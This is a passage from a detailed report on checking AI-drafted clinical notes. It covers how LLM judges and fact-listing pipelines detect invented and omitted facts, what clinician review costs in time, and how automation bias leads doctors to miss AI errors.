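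The sample note also records his smoking as "15 pack-years", but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, so the note adds a quantity he never gave. Someone skimming the note could mistake the change for a harmless translation into medical language.

According to the paper, both judges caught two outright fabrications in this example, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. But neither appears in the printed note, so the example is poor evidence that the permissive judge still catches inventions.

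A single yes-or-no label seems too crude for these cases. Synonyms add no information and should count as supported. A diagnosis that follows from what the doctor said and did could have a separate category, so that the doctor knows to confirm it. Observations that nobody made and plans that nobody proposed are inventions, even when they are probably right.

The strict instruction given to Fox's panel excused justified clinical inference, so the 31.3% does not come from treating every unstated conclusion as an error. The figure cannot be compared directly with Augnito's 35.2%, because Fox counted notes with at least one failure, whereas Augnito's judge assessed individual claims.

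### What a published error rate has to disclose

*Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 review, found that researchers evaluate these tools so differently that products are hard to compare. Fox and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an error rate without seeing how the auditor produced it. That requires publishing at least the unit, the reviewer's exact instructions, and the name and version of any model that applied them.

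The instructions need to specify how serious an error must be before it counts. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but had counted only major or critical gaps, which a buyer could not have guessed from the percentage. The instructions should also specify whether a reasonable inference counts as supported, and whether a fact under the wrong heading counts as recorded.

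Readers also need to know what the auditor looked for. Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for stigmatising language or for errors in medical codes, so their census can't show that the scribes avoided either. They had no clinician-written notes from the same consultations, so they can't say whether the scribes did worse than clinicians would have. Such a comparison would require reviewing both sets of notes under the same instructions.

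The auditor should also state what the scribe received: audio or a clean transcript, and with or without the patient's file.

Sample size limits what even a fully documented test can show. In Fox's sample of 115 notes, the strict panel's rate of 27.8% had a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish two products whose true rates were ten points apart.

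A hospital choosing between two scribes could avoid many of these problems by running both on the same recordings and reviewing all the notes under the same instructions. This need not be expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model fees to audit 565 notes, although playing the audio to the products took much longer. Reviewing the notes again under a more lenient instruction would show whether the better product stays ahead. Scribe A stayed ahead under the more lenient instruction, but Scribes B and C swapped places.

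## Checking records automatically

A hospital that produces thousands of AI-drafted notes a week can't have doctors compare every one with its transcript. Software can make the comparison for between half a cent and 45 cents a note. It is good at finding text that shouldn't be in a note but much worse at detecting omissions, which outnumber other errors in most human audits.

### From shared words to single facts

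The oldest method counts the words a draft shares with a reference note, usually one a clinician wrote. The best-known version is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. Suppose the reference for the knee consultation reads "restart amlodipine at 5 mg". A draft that reads "restart amlodipine at 10 mg" contains four of those five words and scores 80%. "Amlodipine 5 mg resumed" contains three and scores 60%, although it has the right dose. BERTScore, from 2019, compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, so "resumed" can match "restart", but "10" may also score as similar to "5".

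Entailment methods use a model to estimate whether one passage implies another, instead of counting words. SummaC (2022) applied such a model sentence by sentence. "Lungs clear" should fail this check against the transcript, because nothing in the conversation implies it.

Question-answering methods such as QuestEval (2021) generate questions from either the transcript or the draft summary and look for the answers in both. For example, the answer to "What dose of amlodipine should she restart?" might be 5 mg in the transcript but 10 mg in a faulty draft. Questions from the draft test whether it is faithful to the transcript, and questions from the transcript test whether the draft is complete.

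A sentence can also be partly right, so FActScore (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, uses a language model to split a text into single facts and checks each one against a source. In "Restart amlodipine at 5 mg and return in six weeks", the medication instruction is supported but the return date is not, because the GP said four weeks. FActScore gives every fact the same weight and does not look for omissions. FactEHR (2024), which Hossain and colleagues used, checks the facts in each of two notes against the other. It first discards any fact that isn't supported by the note it came from, so that mistakes in the splitting don't affect the score.

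Word overlap became less informative as language models improved. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo summaries with higher ROUGE and BERTScore results had slightly fewer omissions. In summaries by the stronger GPT-4, neither score was significantly related to omissions.

The standard check is now an LLM judge, which needs no reference note and no special training. But the most successful checkers of omissions still split a text into single facts.

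### Why clinicians' notes make a poor answer key

Scores such as ROUGE and FactEHR treat the clinician's note as correct. Fox and colleagues tested that assumption in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 98 clinician-written notes from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, two public collections of simulated consultations. They had a language model compare each note with its transcript and told it to accept valid paraphrases.

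All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient's condition. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. Others were plain errors or removed a doctor's doubt. One doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

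The auditor was a single model applying a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are short by design, so these doctors were not necessarily careless. The notes are still a poor reference for scoring, because a scribe scores higher when it repeats the doctor's mistakes.

Scoring a draft against a therapist's note can also penalize true statements that the note leaves out, as Hossain and colleagues found when they tried to repair incomplete drafts. Their software listed the medical concepts in a transcript and told a language model to add any that were missing from the draft. The revised drafts contained more of the statements in the therapists' notes, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points, but average precision, measured against those notes, fell from 26% to 22%. A language model then checked the 4,703 added statements against the transcripts and found support for 75% of them. The other quarter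 may be inventions or the checker's mistakes.

### Building notes with known errors

To test whether a judge can find an omission, researchers need notes known to lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues built theirs from transcripts. A language model first listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note. Three further passes checked for facts that lacked support, were trivial or could not have come from the transcript. The team dropped any list that still had serious faults after one revision. In a test on consultations whose facts human authors had already listed, the model found 646 of the 650 facts.

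A model then corrected each clinician's note until it matched the list, which produced a "clean" note. The team kept the 17 of 98 corrected notes that still failed the strictest check.

Removing a fact was difficult because the clean clinical notes stated 32% of their facts in more than one place. The team removed every mention of a fact from some test notes and only the main mention from others. A panel of models from two different families then checked that the right text was gone and that the note still read naturally. The panel passed 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention and 114 of 151 attempts to remove only the main one. The team discarded the rest.

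The result was 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The main results use 495 of them, because an earlier experiment had already used the consultations behind the other five. In 202 pairs, the copy has an added or altered detail. In the other 293, it has an omission. The fact is completely gone from 150 of these copies, a fragment of it remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note in 57.

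### What a plain judge catches

The team first tested plain judges, which read the whole note and give one overall answer. They used a model from OpenAI's GPT family in eight designs. The designs varied in whether the judge checked completeness as well as faithfulness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times.

One measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, plus half the share of pairs that tie. Guessing would give 0.5. The best design scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, so its paired discrimination was about 0.63 (0.43 + 0.41/2).

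On added or altered details, the eight designs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. On omissions they ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. A hospital never has a clean twin to compare with, so the team also measured how often each judge flagged a note on its own. These are three of the eight designs:

| What the judge did | Paired result, added or altered details | Paired result, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
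|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked faithfulness, answered yes or no, ran once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked both, answered yes or no, ran eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checked both, gave a score, ran eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. This judge's detection rate was 42.3%, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

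The pairs with added or altered details came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the way the team built them could explain part of the gap. But the best design also did well on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. Its paired result there was 0.83, without a transcript to check against. The omission results have no such outside support because the team found no suitable collection of omissions labelled by independent physicians.

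Rewording the instructions barely helped. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its product, had an instruction that omissions "are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction lowered its paired result on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised it to 0.556.

Running a judge eight times instead of once raised its score by only 0.036 on average. The judges gave the same note the same verdict 93.2% of the time across runs, so there was little random error to average out. The team also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Its best rewrite of the plain judge's instructions raised the score by 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used.

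### Why missing text is hard to find

These failures probably occur because "Is anything missing?" gives a model no passage to examine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. The researchers gave 14 language models an original text, such as a poem, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged an F1 score of 71%. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, the three models they tested found nearly all the inserted lines.

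Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of a text to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, but an auditor can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and this is still worth testing in newer models because a clinical note may lack only one important fact.

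Stronger models do seem to have a smaller gap. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word. Small models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones, while GPT-5.1 caught them only 1.4 to 1.5 times as often. However, the study concludes that GPT-5.1 was mainly more likely to suggest additions. No tested model could reliably name the missing items.

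Evidence from medicine is similar. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked LLM judges whether chatbot answers to patients left out anything important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Adding worked examples to their instructions made them flag more answers but did not help them separate complete answers from incomplete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

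Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The judges' task was harder than checking a note against a transcript, because they had no transcript and had to work out what a good answer should contain.

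Fox and colleagues also cite *Measuring the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Dahlberg and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. The pattern held in three languages.

However, according to Fox and colleagues, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations in a study of mental-health chatbots. F1 depends on how common an error is, which may explain the difference. In one of DeLucia's two datasets, 77% of the answers were incomplete, so a judge that flagged every answer as incomplete would have an F1 of 87% without being able to tell complete answers from incomplete ones. A high F1 for omissions is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find them.

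### Listing the facts first

A model can answer "Does the note mention that amlodipine made her ankles swell?" more easily than "Is anything missing?", because the first question gives it a specific fact to look for. Schumacher and colleagues built MED-OMIT on this principle in 2023. GPT-4 listed the facts in a conversation and checked whether the summary contained each one. It also listed the possible diagnoses and grouped the facts that supported or counted against each.

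MED-OMIT gave each missing fact two penalties. The first was 1 if the fact was critical, 0.5 if it was important and 0.1 otherwise. The second depended on how easily other facts could replace it. If *n* facts pointed to the same underlying cause, the penalty for omitting any one of them was 1/*n*. MED-OMIT then added up the larger of the two penalties for each missing fact. If the swollen ankles were the only sign of a drug side effect, omitting them would add 1 to the total, even if GPT-4 had graded them as minor.

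Doctors agreed with 80% of GPT-4's decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89% of its importance grades. They saw the importance grades before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement on importance.

Fox and colleagues used the same principle to build a pipeline that checks notes in three stages. One model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A third model looks for each remaining fact in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

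The last rule, about critical facts, caught more omissions than averaging the results into a coverage score, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes had 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission had 92.9%. On a subset of 151 pairs, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same individual results, the rule caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

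The second method used one of GEPA's rewritten prompts, which told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, all in a single response. The prompt had failed in the original tests, where the model could not reason before answering. When the researchers let the model reason first, it usually gave clean notes a perfect 10, so they flagged any note that scored lower.

| | Best plain judge | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
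|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired result, added or altered details | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | A score | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt's price is for one run, but the 36.9% figure comes from a majority vote over three runs. Single runs caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the omissions, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

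If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag about 49 of those 200, miss about 151, and wrongly flag about 22 of the 800 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 74, miss about 126, and wrongly flag about 50. Both methods did better on omissions graded critical. The pipeline caught 39.7% of these and the single prompt caught 58.9%.

The pipeline's flags are easier to act on than a score. A doctor who learns that the note may lack a clindamycin allergy can check in seconds, whereas with only a score of 9 she would have to reread the note. But the pipeline is poor at finding inventions, because an invented finding such as "lungs clear" doesn't reduce the number of facts the note covers. A hospital that used it would also need a faithfulness judge. Fox and colleagues cite *CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, as another system that uses separate detectors for hallucinations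 and omissions.

The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. When the team gave a plain judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's paired result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A two-stage version of the pipeline, which gives a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.79 on the same pairs.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles the process that created the benchmark, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. To address this, the team tested a much cruder fact-checking method with different prompts, and it did about as well on the paired measure. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors and had helped design the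 study. The team is also recommending its own method, so the lack of an external test of omissions is a particular problem here.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a note leaves out the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere, as when the swollen ankles appear only under Plan. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four (7.0%), which is barely above its false-alarm rate.

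A checker that does not flag the deletion in these cases may be right, since the information is still in the note. In 37 of the 61 cases, including some excluded from the main analysis for other reasons, the remaining statement was in the assessment or plan, where a careful reader would probably see it. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the statement the team removed, so a doctor who reads only the medication history could miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

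### Other models and more reasoning

The plain judges failed on single notes partly because of the model chosen. The team ran two of the eight designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same instructions. Both still did better on added or altered details, with paired results of 0.95 and 0.96, than on omissions, with 0.55 and 0.68. But the better design flagged 19% to 20% of the notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of the clean ones, which no GPT design had done.

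With Gemini as the checker, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions in the smaller set of 151 pairs, against 16.5% for the plain Gemini judge at the same false-alarm rate. That is a modest gain for a much more complicated system. When the researchers counted any score below 10 as a flag, the plain Gemini judge caught 44.9% of omissions on the full set, with 9.6% false alarms. They chose that cut-off after seeing the results, so it may not work elsewhere, but it still makes sense for a buyer to try a better model before paying for a pipeline.

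Gemini's advantage may come partly from reasoning, which the team could not switch off completely. In a separate test, more reasoning raised the GPT judge's paired result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it made almost no difference with a more elaborate prompt containing eight worked examples. Even with both extra reasoning and the pipeline's list of facts, the plain judge reached 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the two-stage pipeline.

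Extra reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered details, so the gap between these and omissions remained. It did not help with facts that still appeared elsewhere in the note, where results stayed between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Notes from commercial scribes

Each of the benchmark's notes has one deliberate error, whereas a scribe's draft may have several. To see what difference this makes, the team ran three checkers on 261 notes from its census of commercial scribes. The consultations were still simulated, but the products had written the notes and made the errors themselves. The census panel had confirmed an omission in 87 notes and found no error in the other 174.

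| Checker | Omission notes flagged, benchmark | False alarms, benchmark | Omission notes flagged, commercial notes | Flags on notes with no confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection improved, but false alarms rose about eightfold for the pipeline and sevenfold for the single prompt. Many of these alarms may have been correct. The census panel accepted a suspected error only when the evidence was strong, so a note it cleared could still omit something. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each commercial note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

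A hospital would therefore have to set its own cut-off using notes that people had checked. When the team flagged only scores below 8, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same notes they tested it on. A single cut-off may not suit every scribe a hospital uses, since the original rule's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products.

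The pipeline's explanations were more reliable. In 34 of the 45 notes with omissions that it flagged, it named a fact that matched the omission the panel had confirmed. This figure is approximate because the team judged matches by shared words. The matches matter because doctors couldn't act on the flags if they usually pointed to the wrong fact.

### Which errors software can screen for

Software can already screen for invented and altered details if it has an accurate transcript. The plain Gemini judge flagged 91% of the benchmark notes with an added or altered detail and only 2% of the clean ones. Detection will probably be lower on natural errors. On MEDEC's physician-labelled errors, the best GPT design caught 51% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, though it had no transcript. The judge's instructions also have to specify which clinical inferences are acceptable.

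Comparing a summary with the transcript can't catch a misheard dose, but a checker that also has the patient's file could notice that the dose is unusual for that patient. Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a checker with access to the patient's file, and it agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. This rate doesn't measure how many errors the checker caught, because if 93% of the statements were correct, a checker that approved all of them would agree with the clinicians about as often. The file also can't confirm a decision the doctor first made that day.

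When software flags a possible omission, such as a missing allergy, the flag is worth a doctor's time. But even the single prompt missed 41% of the critical omissions in the benchmark, so a hospital can't let doctors skip the notes that the software doesn't flag.

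## What review costs, and what reviewers miss before they sign

Someone still has to read every draft before signing it. That takes time, and hospitals buy scribes largely to save time. Several large studies have measured how much time scribes save, but few have measured how carefully doctors checked the drafts before signing.

### How much time scribes save

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or a control group. Over two months, the physicians with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

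The physicians used the scribes for only about a third of their visits, so the saving on each of those notes was probably larger. If Nabla's entire 9.5% saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, they saved about 32% of the writing time on those notes. This assumes that notes for those visits would normally take about as long to write as the others.

Physicians with either product also reported less burnout and a lighter workload, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. On average, the physicians reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The trial measured time and opinions, so it can't show how many of those inaccuracies ended up in signed notes.

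Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five US academic medical centres, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe between 2023 and 2025. They compared how working time changed for clinicians with and without access. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, about a tenth of their previous documentation time. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

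Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation. They may be the ones the software suited best, and at four of the five centres clinicians had chosen to have it, so a hospital that gave everyone a scribe might see a smaller saving. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) highlights a much larger saving from the same study, 94 minutes in the electronic record among trainee doctors, but that figure is uncertain because only 37 trainees had a scribe.

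In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, outside observers timed the GPs, which is more reliable than asking them to estimate their own time. The GPs spent 42.7 seconds less on documentation per consultation when they used the scribe, but the consultations were no shorter overall, and the GPs had to review every summary.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 14 studies and found a moderate reduction in documentation workload (0.71 standard deviations). The results varied widely, and most of the research was low quality. A hospital study listed in Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) also found a lighter documentation burden. It compared the same kind of work before and after the hospitals introduced the scribe, so other changes there over that period could have contributed.

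AI scribes often make clinical notes quicker to write but longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study that found a modest reduction in documentation time along with longer notes. O'Kane and colleagues found the same combination in several earlier studies, and clinicians typed a smaller share of the text themselves. A doctor reviewing such a note therefore has more text to read that she didn't write.

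### When checking uses up the saving

Estimates of how long review takes differ greatly. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. This saves time only if writing the note would have taken longer. Before they adopted scribes, the clinicians in Rotenstein's study spent about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, or about eight minutes per visit if they saw 20 patients in that time. With 4.5 minutes of editing, they would save about 3.5 minutes per visit, but a doctor who normally writes a note in three minutes would lose 1.5.

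The margin is narrower for a busy GP. Suppose the GP in the knee consultation sees 26 patients a day and the scribe saves her 42.7 seconds on each, or 18.5 minutes in total. That saving presumably allows for the quick review the GPs in the study were already doing. This is what happens if she checks more thoroughly:

| Extra checking per note | Extra time per day | Effect on her day |
|---|---|---|
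| None | None | 18.5 minutes saved |
| 20 seconds on medicines, allergies and follow-up | 8.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes saved |
| 1 minute to reread the whole draft | 26 minutes | 7.5 minutes lost |
| 6 minutes to read the transcript as well | 156 minutes | More than 2 hours lost |

The last row assumes a ten-minute consultation at 150 spoken words a minute. That gives a 1,500-word transcript, which takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. No clinic could check every note that way. Rotenstein's average saving of 16 minutes, spread over 20 visits, is too small to make up for it, at 48 seconds a visit.

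A doctor might accept losing the time in return for a fuller note or a less tiring day, so the scribe could still be worth buying. But a hospital cannot count the full 18.5 minutes as a benefit and also tell regulators that its doctors check each draft closely, unless it has measured both the time saved and the checking in the same clinic.

Doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages face a similar trade-off. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft, but that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that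 got no reply, so staff may have had to read many drafts they didn't need.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world trials edited nearly every draft before sending it. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and compared AI drafts with real responses.

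### What doctors change, and why edits are not errors

The software can record every edit automatically, so hospitals and vendors are tempted to use edits to measure accuracy. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with final notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine, covering 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and two commercial AI scribes. The clinicians had made 1,804 edits (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions), or about nine per note.

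The researchers grouped these into 713 passages and labelled what had changed in each, sometimes with more than one label. Orders, tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medicines in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved a switch between lay and medical terms, and 4.1% a change in how certain the note sounded.

So most edits concerned clinical content, but that doesn't mean the draft was wrong. These examples come from the study's coding scheme:

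| Draft | Edited version | Was the draft wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Keppra one pump BID" | "Keppra 500 mg BID" | Yes: an epilepsy drug had a meaningless dose |
| "epilepsy" | "refractory focal epilepsy" | No, but it was less specific |
| "pain" | "myalgia" | No: the doctor preferred the medical word |
| "due to" | "likely due to" | Only if the doctor had expressed doubt in the visit |
| Nothing | "lives with spouse" | Only if someone had said so and it mattered |

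An edit count can therefore overstate the number of errors. The survey by Blease and colleagues also suggests this. Of the GPs using scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, but 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes. Unless the two groups barely overlapped, many of those corrections must have been matters of taste or detail.

An edit count can also be too low, because an error that the doctor misses produces no edit. If the GP rewrites twenty phrases in the knee note but leaves in the error "no known allergies", she will look diligent in the log. If she signs the draft untouched, nobody can tell from the log whether the draft was perfect or she didn't read it. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study left 14.9% of drafts unedited, which could include both perfect drafts and unread ones. Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes, so their study can't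 help with this.

Counting errors requires comparing the transcript, the draft and the signed note. An error in the draft counts as a catch if it is gone from the signed note and as a miss if it remains. Edits that don't correct an error count as neither.

### Automation bias, fatigue and lack of time

A doctor can miss an error because she is rushed or tired, or because she trusts the software. Only the last is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Researchers later found the same tendency in doctors who used computerised advice.

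Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, note that automation bias leads to errors of both commission and omission. People make errors of commission when they go along with something wrong in the machine's output, such as "lungs clear". They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. For example, if the GP forgets the swollen ankles because the draft doesn't mention them, the record will leave them out too.

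*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
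|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Tiredness can't easily explain these gaps, because a tired radiologist should do worse whether the suggestion is right or wrong. But the gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the help from correct ones. Rating a mammogram also differs from reviewing a note, because a radiologist has to make a difficult judgement about an image, while a doctor reading a draft already knows much of what happened in the visit.

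Fatigue and time pressure would make doctors miss errors even in a draft written by a colleague. A rushed doctor may never reach the last paragraph, and a tired one may read it without taking it in. Automation bias can affect even a rested doctor who has enough time and reads every line, but believes the draft because the software is usually right. These causes overlap in a clinic, and Stoiacovici and colleagues note that workload affects automation bias. The distinction still matters to hospitals because the remedies differ, and longer appointments would help a rushed doctor but might not reduce automation bias.

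People also tend to trust software more as it improves, which could cancel out some of the improvement. Suppose a scribe makes 100 errors and a doctor catches 67, leaving 33 in the signed notes. A new version makes only 50, but the doctor now checks less carefully and catches 17, which again leaves 33. No study of scribes has shown such a steep drop in the share of errors caught, but the example shows why fewer errors in drafts don't guarantee fewer in signed notes.

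Stoiacovici and colleagues looked for this link between trust and checking at a large Romanian hospital. Of the 126 staff who answered their survey, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they checked 70% of its outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had seen an error that could have affected a patient, and those who trusted the software more tended to check less of its output.

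The correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and a survey can't show whether trusting more leads people to check less or checking less gives them fewer reasons for distrust. The 70% is also self-reported, so the true share may be lower.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers of such notes mostly have to spot misheard words. But a language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and medically plausible, and Raka and colleagues conclude that published studies of scribes don't show whether clinicians catch them.

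The most direct test used messages instead of notes. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

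- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

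Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place, and their edit logs would still have shown evidence of review.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, and also mention confirmation bias and overwork. Because no comparison group wrote replies without drafts, the study can't separate these causes or show how many physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis unaided. If five in 20 would have missed it anyway, the draft caused only some of the misses in the headline figure.

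The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians' mistakes could not harm anyone. In their own clinics, the physicians might have taken more care, or less if they had many other messages to answer.

These results apply only partly to AI scribes. A doctor who signs a visit note was in the room, so she can check the draft against her memory. The physicians in Biro's study had never met the patients, but they could read each patient's whole message next to the reply. A doctor using a scribe has no record of the conversation as short as those messages.

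### Natural errors in discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv preprint, October 2026) reports that doctors in a paediatric emergency department trial caught some kinds of error much more often than others. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to have their discharge documents prepared either from standard templates or by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

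Nobody planted errors in this trial, so the doctors faced the mistakes the model happened to make. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected before signing | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With 22 errors of each kind, the difference is too large to dismiss as chance, even if some errors came from the same drafts. One possible explanation is that doctors compare a draft with their memory of what they did. A treatment that never happened conflicts with that memory, but a wrong expansion of the doctor's own shorthand puts a real medical phrase where she expects one, so she may read what she meant instead of what is there. As a hypothetical example, "OE" in a child's chart could stand for "on examination" or for "otitis externa",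 an infection of the ear canal. If the doctor meant "on examination" and the draft said "otitis externa", it would record an infection the child didn't have, and the sentence might still look normal at a glance.

The missed errors seem to have done little damage. Reviewers found no discrepancy with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records meant for doctors, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. That is reassuring about this department and this model, but 117 records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. If one record in 100 had such an error, a sample of 117 would include none of them about 31% of the time.

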